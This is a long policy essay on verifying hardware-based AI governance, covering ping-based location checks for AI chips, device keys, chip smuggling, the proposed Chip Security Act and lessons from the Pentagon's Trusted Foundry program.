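# Lessons from defense trusted supply for verifying hardware-based AI governance

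## On-chip governance features and defense chip assurance

Hardware-based AI governance regulates artificial intelligence through the specialized chips that train and run AI models. It relies on on-chip governance features, functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip) that report or limit the chip's location or use for a regulator or treaty partner. Most of these features are still proposals or early products. Defense agencies have worked for decades on two closely related problems: how to trust chips they did not make and how to protect chips they no longer hold. Their record is the closest available substitute for a trial of the AI proposals.

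### Why regulators look to chips

Training a leading AI model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rest much of the case for hardware on the fact that chips, unlike data and algorithms, can't be copied at almost no cost. A chip's owner can also keep others from using it, and very few firms can make one. Nvidia dominates design, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates fabrication. High-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

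Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that computing power can also be counted. The EU AI Act already uses such a count to place extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But developers supply the figure themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking it in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

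Export controls have a similar gap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but officials have good information about a chip only until it is exported, and little afterwards. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way to learn who possessed the chips after export. It cites a reported case in which a shell company in Malaysia bought 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The chips stayed in a local data center long enough to satisfy inspectors, then went to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and can be set up within days, while investigators may need years to expose it. Because officials cannot tell smugglers from harmless buyers, the controls restrict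 both.

The working paper dates from December 2024, and the problem has continued since. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used dummy servers in place of real ones already on their way to China. Late in the year, the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET relayed a Bloomberg report of Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). The server builder Gigabyte then confirmed that the machines had first gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia.

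### Reporting location, reporting use, limiting use

Ansari counts 20 proposed hardware mechanisms. For most purposes it is enough to ask which of three functions a mechanism performs.

The first is to report location, which a commercial tool already does. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It put current coverage at over 100,000 chips, but according to O'Gara and colleagues, training a single frontier system typically takes more than 100,000. Researchers have mostly studied a more specific method, ping-based location verification,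 which sets an upper limit on a chip's distance from trusted servers by timing its signed replies.

A chip with usage metering would record how much computation it performs. A developer could give a regulator signed totals from all the chips in a training run, and the regulator could compare the sum with a legal threshold without seeing the data or the code. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against anyone who wants to cheat. Ansari judges that governance-grade metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have it.

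Some proposals go further and would limit how a chip can be used. An offline licence is a signed permission, loaded onto the chip without a network connection, that lets the chip perform a set amount of work. The chip then slows down or stops until the next licence is loaded, which an exporter could withhold if the chip turned up in the wrong country. Another proposal would cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could run ordinary workloads but could not connect thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

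Nvidia now requires location reports from some customers, but it publicly opposes limits such as remote shut-off. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted the company in August as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

American legislators have also focused mostly on location. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. It would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The committee's text is looser than this summary. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, under which a "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count. An earlier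 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed audits and company certifications alongside ping-based verification. Congress could therefore pass the bill, and the Commerce Department could carry it out, without any new on-chip features. The bill was still pending on December 3, 2026, with some prospect of a place in the annual defense bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

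### One chip from design to data center

An Nvidia chip that ends up in a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, would pass through several companies before reaching the customer.

| Step | What happens | Who has custody |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers produce the files that describe the circuit | The designer (Nvidia); no physical chip exists yet |
| Fabrication | A foundry, a factory that makes chips to another company's design, prints the circuit on silicon wafers | The foundry (TSMC) |
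| Packaging | Workers cut the wafer up and mount the bare chip, with its memory, on a base that carries its electrical contacts | The foundry or a packaging contractor |
| Test | Machines power the chip up and sort good parts from bad | A test contractor or the foundry |
| Key loading | Each chip receives a secret of its own, commonly during test | Whoever runs the test floor; the designer keeps the records |
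| Server assembly | A builder mounts the chip in a server with other chips, power and cooling | The server builder (Super Micro, Dell, Gigabyte and others) |
| Sale and installation | The server passes to the customer, directly or through middlemen | Distributor, reseller, shipper, then the data-center operator |

A chip's *maker* is the group of companies that design, fabricate, package and test it. Its *holder* is whoever physically possesses it at a given moment, lawfully or not. Its *verifier* is the regulator, exporter or treaty partner that relies on what the chip reports. BIS, the verifier in most current proposals, does not have custody of the chip at any stage in the table, so it must rely on the maker's account for the first five rows and the holder's account for the last.

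Anyone who copies a chip's secret key during the brief loading step could impersonate the chip for the rest of its life. Some designs reduce this risk by having the chip generate its own key, but someone must still honestly record each chip's identity.

The last stage of the supply chain is long and hard to observe. Avellar and Grunewald report that a few large distributors, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell mostly to resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world. Once a reseller has passed a chip on, Nvidia and the server builder bear no legal responsibility for what follows unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion, a standard that includes a duty to ask about warning signs. Foreign resellers remain liable under American law, but to trace chips through them, American officials would need access to company records abroad and perhaps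 inspections there. Location pings do not fill this gap, because a chip in a crate or warehouse cannot answer them until someone installs it and connects it to a network.

### How a chip proves what it is

A year after the sale, the exporter wants to know whether the chip in Johor is the one it sold and whether it still runs approved firmware. The secret from the key-loading step is the *device key*, a cryptographic key unique to that chip. The maker's database holds a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them. The exporter's server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the device key, and the server checks the signature against the public key. The number is new each time, so a recording of an old reply would fail. The exchange proves that something with the device key answered, but it proves that the chip itself answered only if the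 key has never left the chip.

The *root of trust*, the small part of the chip whose correct behaviour every other security check assumes, protects the key. It runs first when the chip powers up and computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware. Depending on the design, it then records the fingerprint or blocks firmware that lacks the maker's signature. No other check on the chip can verify the root of trust itself. If someone at the factory had altered that circuit, the Johor chip could produce false reports with valid signatures.

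The key and the fingerprint together allow *remote attestation*, in which a device sends a distant verifier a signed report of what it is and what software it runs. The exporter can then confirm that this is the chip it sold and that it runs approved firmware. Google already uses the technique to check chips in its own data centers, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). But Google both holds and verifies those chips, so it has no reason to cheat, while the operator in Johor might. Commercial versions of these protections are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, according to the same CNAS report.

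So the maker may add physical protection, which comes in three kinds. A *tamper-resistant* package takes an attacker time and money to open. A *tamper-evident* package shows lasting marks if it has been opened, but someone has to travel to Johor to see them. A *tamper-responding* package destroys its secrets when someone opens it, including the device key, so the exporter's next challenge gets no valid reply. The exporter must then decide whether the missing reply means an attack, a dead chip or an unplugged cable.

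CNAS recommended tamper-evidence as the feasible next step wherever occasional physical inspections are possible, with stronger protection to follow in later generations of chips. Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard for treaties in general, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of interference with nuclear material and equipment. Tamper-evidence is a sensible engineering compromise, but it shifts much of the work from the chip designer to the inspector, so any estimate of the hardware's cost is incomplete unless it includes inspections.

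### The two defense questions

Advocates of on-chip features often cite military precedent. The CNAS working paper, for example, states that variants of these mechanisms are already widely used in defense products. Wide use shows that an agency thought a protection was worth buying, but not how well it worked. That depends on which of two questions the agency was trying to answer.

Government agencies that use chips made by others have to decide whether to trust them. The US Department of Defense has addressed this through its Trusted Foundry program, which pays for and accredits suppliers that make military chips under security rules. Other programs examine finished chips for *hardware trojans*, which are hidden malicious changes to a circuit. Trust also becomes a concern for products already in service when they are alleged to contain kill switches, hidden means of disabling equipment remotely.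 Foreign governments that fly the American F-35 fighter, for example, have had to ask whether they can trust equipment from the United States.

The other question is whether an agency can protect a chip that someone else holds. Anti-tamper programs try to protect the sensitive technology inside exported weapons from the people who now hold them. Some military hardware works only with permission. For instance, a receiver needs current keys to use the encrypted GPS signal. Trusted Platform Modules, small security chips in government computers, let an administrator check remotely what software a machine has started. Custodians must individually track every *controlled cryptographic item*, a class of unclassified US cryptographic equipment, through cryptographic accounts. *End-use checks* are visits or queries after export to confirm that the location and use of goods match the licence.

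The Johor chip raises both questions. It comes from a foundry in Taiwan and sits in a building in Malaysia, and an American regulator wants to rely on its reports. A Chinese treaty partner relying on the same reports would also have to trust the chip's American designer, which makes the first question even harder.

Four questions apply to every defense case: what the protection assured, against whom, what resources it required, and how its failures were discovered. The alleged dummy servers illustrate all four. A site check that relies on appearances assures the verifier that equipment resembling the licensed servers is in the room. This offers some protection against a careless customer but very little against a determined smuggler. The check requires an inspector's time and travel. The public learned of the alleged deception from a criminal indictment. The last question is the easiest to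 neglect because a protection appears reliable when nobody discovers its failures.

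## Location verification for AI chips

Location reporting is the only on-chip governance feature already in commercial use. Its purpose is narrow, which is to check whether a chip licensed for export to Johor, for example, is still near Johor. The best-studied method relies on timing, and most of its strengths and weaknesses follow from simple arithmetic.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification times the identity check in which a chip signs a random number. The verifier uses a landmark, a trusted server in a known location, such as Singapore.

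1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip returns the signed number.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

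*distance (km) ≤ 100 × round trip (ms)*

A reply after 12 ms puts the chip within 1,200 km of Singapore. This rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 ms.

Real replies always take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables bend, routers queue messages, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If signing takes 3 ms, the bound grows by 300 km, which makes it less useful but still correct. A holder can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but making it look nearer would require a signal faster than light. Forwarding the challenge from a computer in Johor to a chip in Hainan doesn't help either, because the computer would have to wait for the extra trip. The figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes ordinary glass fibre. Radio signals through air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond,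 so a cautious verifier could use that speed instead. The 12 ms reply would then allow 1,800 km, which still falls short of Hainan.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little, since the delay may come from a busy network. A reply after 30 ms shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, a range that includes both Johor and Hainan. Verifiers therefore need landmarks close to the data centers they want to check. Some places are much harder to verify than Johor. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 ms to rule out a chip in China.

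In April 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which separates the problem of finding a chip anywhere in the world from the easier one of showing that it is outside a restricted country. IAPS thought the easier check was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, and estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

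IAPS also warned that moderately or highly capable adversaries could still manipulate timing methods. Part of that warning concerns systems that estimate a chip's likely position from typical network delays. An unusually fast private line can make a distant chip look closer than it is. The distance bound avoids this problem because it assumes the fastest possible signal, but this also makes the circle where the chip could be larger.

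### When the key leaves the chip

The distance calculation locates whichever device signed the reply. If someone copies the device key from the chip to another machine, they can keep that machine in Johor and move the chip to Shenzhen. The signatures would still be valid and the replies would still be quick, so the check would not detect that the chip had moved.

The system's security therefore depends on how hard it is to extract a key. Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that current methods rely on keys in Nvidia's Confidential Compute, a set of features that protects data while a chip processes it. Like most commercial protections, it is vulnerable to advanced attackers with physical access. An attacker would need specialized laboratory equipment and would have to repeat the work for every chip, because each has its own key. That should deter many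 smugglers, but it may not deter a government with its own laboratories.

Tee and Happel propose instead to identify a GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip) by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their program makes the processing units inside a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which the units reach it varies from chip to chip. The maker would run this program on each chip before sale, using many random starting values called seeds, and store the results. After the sale, a landmark would send the chip a seed it had never used, then check both the answer and how long it took.

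The researchers tried the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through a cloud provider. They ran it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and two as the test. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.3% to 99.5%. Taking the better match of two runs raised accuracy to 100%, with an interval from 98.5% to 100%.

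This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of 100,000, and Tee and Happel say that larger numbers would probably require more stored fingerprints. They also leave open whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes, and whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough not to need the real one.

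Timing may be the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation is 29 ms. That corresponds to 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel recognise that the program must run in a consistent time that nobody can shorten, but their experiment tested identification and did not try to locate a chip. Registration would also take time. Weekly checks over five years would use 260 seeds per chip, and at eight stored runs per seed, the maker would have to run each chip for about 100 minutes before shipping it. For now, location verification still depends on the key.

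### CSET's comparison of methods

There are much simpler alternatives to pings, such as sending an inspector or asking for a video call. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of three analysts who compared the options for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and satellite, network-based and ping-based geolocation.

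CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. This means an outsider can check the result, the result is precise enough to use, a dishonest holder will struggle to fake it, and the verifier can run the check again. Repeatability matters because the Malaysian shell company passed one inspection and its chips still left later.

Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. CSET's analysts recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria. Their cost simulation supported using pings, with inspections as a supplement.

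It may seem odd that the least precise form of geolocation was the one to qualify. The 2024 estimates from IAPS show the trade-off.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | 3 to 100 m | Cheap to falsify; signals may not reach a chip indoors |
| Network-based | 50 to 500 m | Relies on insecure public infrastructure |
| Ping-based | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs well-placed, trusted landmarks |

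IAPS estimated that falsifying a GPS position can cost as little as $200. Three-metre precision is useless if the chip's holder can fake the location, and an export regulator mostly needs to know which country the chip is in.

Network-based evidence of a chip's location can be misleading. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips, including 374 from the advanced Blackwell generation, through publicly exposed monitoring software at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that such addresses are not definitive, since an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware sits somewhere else. An operator could just as easily route traffic through another country while the hardware sits in China. Lava's finding is a good reason to start an investigation,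 but weak evidence of where the chips are.

Ping-based verification passed CSET's security test even though an attacker with a good laboratory might extract a key. This is consistent if "secure" means secure against commercial smugglers, who account for the cases American prosecutors have brought so far. A treaty partner worried about a rival state would need a stricter test. Feldgoise himself told Tavenner that the method has "serious limitations".

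### Stored, shipped and silent chips

A chip in transit cannot respond to pings, so American authorities have tracked shipments by other means. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to go to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The shipments included products from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD. Such a tracker follows the goods only while it stays with them, and officials have to suspect a shipment before they can choose to track it.

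Storage creates a similar gap. A data center may have good reasons to keep spare chips on a shelf for months, but a landmark's measurements cannot distinguish them from chips that a smuggler has sold.

A chip that never contacts a landmark server is the most serious of these cases because the smuggler doesn't have to fake anything. The chip can run in Shenzhen without revealing its location, and faults, repairs and network changes can also stop legitimate chips from making contact. If that happened to 1% of 100,000 chips each month, officials would have to distinguish any smuggled chips from 1,000 innocent cases.

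A missing reply can still be useful evidence. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment would have contained no device keys, so an inspector who requested a signed reply from each machine would have detected them at once. Feldgoise describes a similarly modest purpose for location verification, which is to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

A stronger response would be "region locking", which IAPS discusses, in which a chip stops working or loses some capability when it cannot confirm its location. The holder would then lose out if the chip failed to report. But this would turn location reporting into a limit on use, which Nvidia opposes.

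### How many chips go missing

Nobody knows how many diverted chips a location verification system would need to find. Indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten diversion schemes, and Feldgoise treats that count as a minimum.

Some individual cases are large. In the dummy-server indictment, prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that about $510 million of this equipment allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, also reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

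Trade records give far smaller numbers. The American nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that had passed through Southeast Asia in a consistent pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS counted only records that named the chips, which smugglers have a strong incentive to avoid doing.

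Researchers use statistical models to estimate how many chips are smuggled undetected. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, equal to 10% of the country's capacity for training AI models. High-end estimates put that share at 40%. Tavenner reports a newer figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined, equal in computing power to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

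An Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a nonfactor" and put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", The Vanguard USA reports. This doesn't really contradict the models, because Nvidia was counting diversion that had reached a court and the models are meant to estimate diversion that has not. The models' estimates rest on uncertain assumptions, but the court figure is almost certainly too low as a measure of total smuggling. The same uncertainty will make any location system hard to evaluate, because officials can count the chips it flags but not those it misses.

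### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

There is little doubt that location reporting is feasible, since Nvidia has built a version. By December 2025, the company had demonstrated it privately, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. An Nvidia official described it as optional software that would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers run by Nvidia.

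Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that the customer installs on its servers. The program reads operating data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers have an ordinary reason to want the product because it shows them idle machines, high temperatures and failing parts. It is also free, according to Exame.

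The software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin have the cryptographic attestation that confirms a component is genuine. The smuggled chips in the C4ADS records include H100s, which are Hopper chips and so lack this attestation, and A100s, which are older and not supported at all.

Nvidia made the tool compulsory in stages. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that new cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to enroll to gain official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that the program remained voluntary for others and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the wider requirement of November 30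 came with a promise to check customer sites after delivery.

Nvidia's announcement omitted much of what a verifier would want to know. Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would establish location during BIS audits. The method for establishing location is the most important omission. If Nvidia's servers measure how long the chips take to return signed replies, Fleet Intelligence could belong to the ping-based category that CSET accepted. If the tool mostly relays what the customer's software reports, it looks more like the inventory tools that CSET rejected as insecure.

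Coverage is another weakness. The program's roughly 100,000 chips amount to less than a quarter of the number allegedly smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and until November nearly all of the program's chips belonged to operators who had volunteered. The new rule reaches companies that deal openly with Nvidia and value the relationship, but a shell company that buys from a reseller and plans to ship the servers onward has no reason to install anything.

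Nvidia also controls most of the evidence, because it makes the chips, keeps the key records and runs the cloud service. BIS would therefore be relying on a company that profits from the sales under review. The reports could still be accurate, but a government audit would need some independent way to test them.

Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using the chip. Chinese firms can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia without moving any hardware, and a ping would correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. On November 16, the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

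### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require high-performance AI chips to include "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

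The House committee approved the revised bill on March 26, 2026, but neither chamber had yet voted on it, and the revised wording does not require trackers embedded in chips. Some accounts overstate both the vote and the bill's contents. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), for example, says Congress approved the bill and describes it as embedding tracking technology directly in chips.

The most detailed recent text is an amendment dated June 28, 2026. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed to add the measure to the annual defense authorization bill. Like the committee's version, it defines a chip security mechanism broadly. The full definition covers four routes:

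- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Commerce Secretary considers reliable that all the chips are accounted for, if the American company keeps secure control of them;
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark, using software or firmware;
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

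The audits and the pings would meet CSET's criteria. The company statements are harder to defend, because the verifier would rely on the word of whoever controls the chips. The statements do make commercial sense for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad. Congress would in effect be trusting some chip holders more than others, and the amendment lets the Secretary vary the requirements by region and company.

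Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. This timetable is about the same as the horizon Avellar and Grunewald use for near-term verification methods. The final rule could require companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is outside a prohibited destination. This would give officials a formal way to deal with chips that don't respond to location checks.

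Other clauses limit the law's requirements. It would not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, though read strictly, this wording does not forbid the Secretary from requiring them. The Secretary could also waive the requirements in some circumstances if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, as would products not designed or marketed for data centers. The second exemption could matter because Lava's inventory included 1,156 RTX 4090 gaming cards, a model under export restrictions since 2023.

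Whether the bill passes depends on the defense legislation. The House passed its version of that legislation on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

If the amendment became law as written, the first requirements would rely on whatever protection the device key already has. The final rule on location would be due one year after enactment. A year later, Commerce would have to report on ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat them at scale.

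## The Trusted Foundry program and AI chips made abroad

A device key is only as secure as the facility that installs it on the chip, and most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan. The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when chip production was moving to Asia. In response, it paid an American company to make its most sensitive chips in the United States under security rules.

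### What the Pentagon bought from IBM

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) traces the Trusted Foundry program to 2003, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure chips for weapons, intelligence and communication systems. The following year, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the program around a contract with IBM. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that IBM was the only US-based company able to supply advanced chips in a trusted environment.

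Under the arrangement, cleared staff handled the designs and wafers, IBM controlled custody at each step, and the government had a guaranteed place on the production lines. It needed the guarantee because it is a poor customer by commercial standards. According to testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security* (2015), the Pentagon accounts for less than 1% of the chip market. It orders in small batches and may need the same part for decades, while a phone company orders millions and switches to newer chips within a few years.

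The total cost is hard to determine. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) lists $33.3 million for Trusted Foundry in fiscal 2013 and $34.7 million in 2014, and projects about $30 million a year through 2019. That covers only one agency's budget line, and weapons programs presumably paid for their own chips separately. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes a much larger later agreement, which would average $310 million a year if the government spent all of it. Both figures are small compared with the $5 billion to $10 billion that a Pentagon official told the House committee it would cost to bring a factory up to date. The Pentagon was adding security to production lines that commercial customers mostly paid for.

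The Pentagon also used trusted production lines for few of its chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2016) says trusted suppliers provided "only a small fraction" of the chips in defense systems, and that the rest came largely from the commercial supply chain. The Pentagon told the House committee that a survey had found 139 government programs using the former IBM foundry, 120 of which required its trusted services. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer, testified that the Navy bought commercial circuit boards by the rack.

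### What accreditation covers

In 2006 the Pentagon began accrediting other companies, mainly for older technologies. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, runs the process. By October 2015 it had accredited 72 suppliers, according to testimony before the House committee. Twenty-two were foundries, and the others did work such as design, mask making, packaging and testing.

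An applicant must obtain security clearances for its site and staff. DMEA then checks whether the company can keep an assured chain of custody, prevent changes to a design during manufacture and protect the design from reverse engineering. DMEA's definition of "trusted", as quoted in slides from the trade group NDIA (2023), is based on "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a component.

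Accreditation therefore provides a good deal of evidence about a supplier but no direct evidence about a particular chip. A congressman asked at the hearing whether the Pentagon kept people at the foundries or checked the chips when they arrived. Kristen Baldwin, the official responsible for systems engineering, answered by describing the accreditation process. The Pentagon had laboratories that examined chips, but Hamilton told the committee that they could not screen the hundreds of thousands of microelectronic parts the Pentagon used, and that testing could not really solve the problem.

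It is hard to tell how well the process worked. No witness at the open hearing reported a sabotaged chip from an accredited supplier, but that could mean either that clearances and custody records kept saboteurs out or that nobody examined enough chips to find a bad one. The program's best-documented failure concerned supply, so nobody could miss it.

### IBM sells the factories

Accredited suppliers also promise continuity, which later slides from NDIA (2024) describe as having no "reasonable threats related to disruption of supply". But IBM was losing about $750 million a year on chipmaking, a Pentagon official told the House committee. In October 2014, IBM announced it would transfer the business to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The transfer was complete by July 2015.

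The government had little power to stop IBM from leaving. Its first agreement with IBM had run for ten years, but the second was a one-year contract with ten years of options. IBM had been the only bidder, and those were the terms it would accept.

Officials preserved access. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a national security review of the sale led to a separate American subsidiary with a special security agreement, which let the government move its contract there. DMEA granted the plants interim accreditation. Pentagon officials told the committee that supply was safe for the next few years, but Mak was not convinced it was safe for even one. The Pentagon also asked its agencies to budget for "lifetime buys", meaning enough of an at-risk chip to last as long as the weapon that used it. In June 2016 it reached a seven-year agreement with GlobalFoundries, the Congressional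 Research Service reports.

One official testified that losing the foundry would cost the Pentagon more than $1 billion, while a written answer after the hearing put the effect in the hundreds of millions. Mak attributed the predicament to a strategy that had addressed two risks, malicious content getting into chips and secrets getting out, but neglected the risk of depending on one company. An advisory board had urged action a decade earlier.

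The damage to the program's access to advanced processes lasted longer. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips. Merritt's *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (2017) reports that the Pentagon's single advanced trusted factory was then limited to 32 nm and above. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* later put the limit at 14 nm, when TSMC and Samsung were ramping up 7 nm production. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says the program's most advanced generation in about 2018 was 90 nm, which is much older. The sources may be counting different plants or levels of accreditation. By any of these figures, the program could not have made a leading AI chip.

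IBM's sale was only part of the reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* puts the American share of world fabrication capacity at around 37% in 1990 and 10% in 2022. In 2006, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, expected American production to stay strong enough for defense needs for another 10 to 20 years. The National Academies note that the task force did not foresee the large subsidies for chip factories abroad.

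An AI regulator would have even less buying power than the Pentagon, because it would buy no chips. Its advantage is legal, since the Commerce Department can block a chip's export, and that matters far more to Nvidia than a small defense order mattered to IBM.

### Where a chip could be compromised

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips need. They see this concentration as an advantage for a treaty, since inspectors would have few sites to watch. But the concentration also means that a disloyal employee or a coerced company at one of those sites could affect a large share of the world's AI chips. The production step affected would determine how serious this is and whether a verifier could notice it.

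Masks are plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A change to a mask repeats in every chip printed from it, so an insider in mask making could weaken any feature that depends on fixed circuitry, including the root of trust, usage metering and the check on an offline licence. Ansari describes a proposed design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each checking licences against a public key written into the circuit by the mask. Spreading the blocks out makes it harder for a chip's holder to disable them all after sale, but it helps much less against a mask change, because one altered pattern could repeat across all 10,000.

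The verifier's best chance to catch this change is to compare the mask data with the designer's original files before production begins. Afterwards, laboratories can try to find it in a few sample chips, but each chip might have 80 billion transistors, as the Nvidia H100 does.

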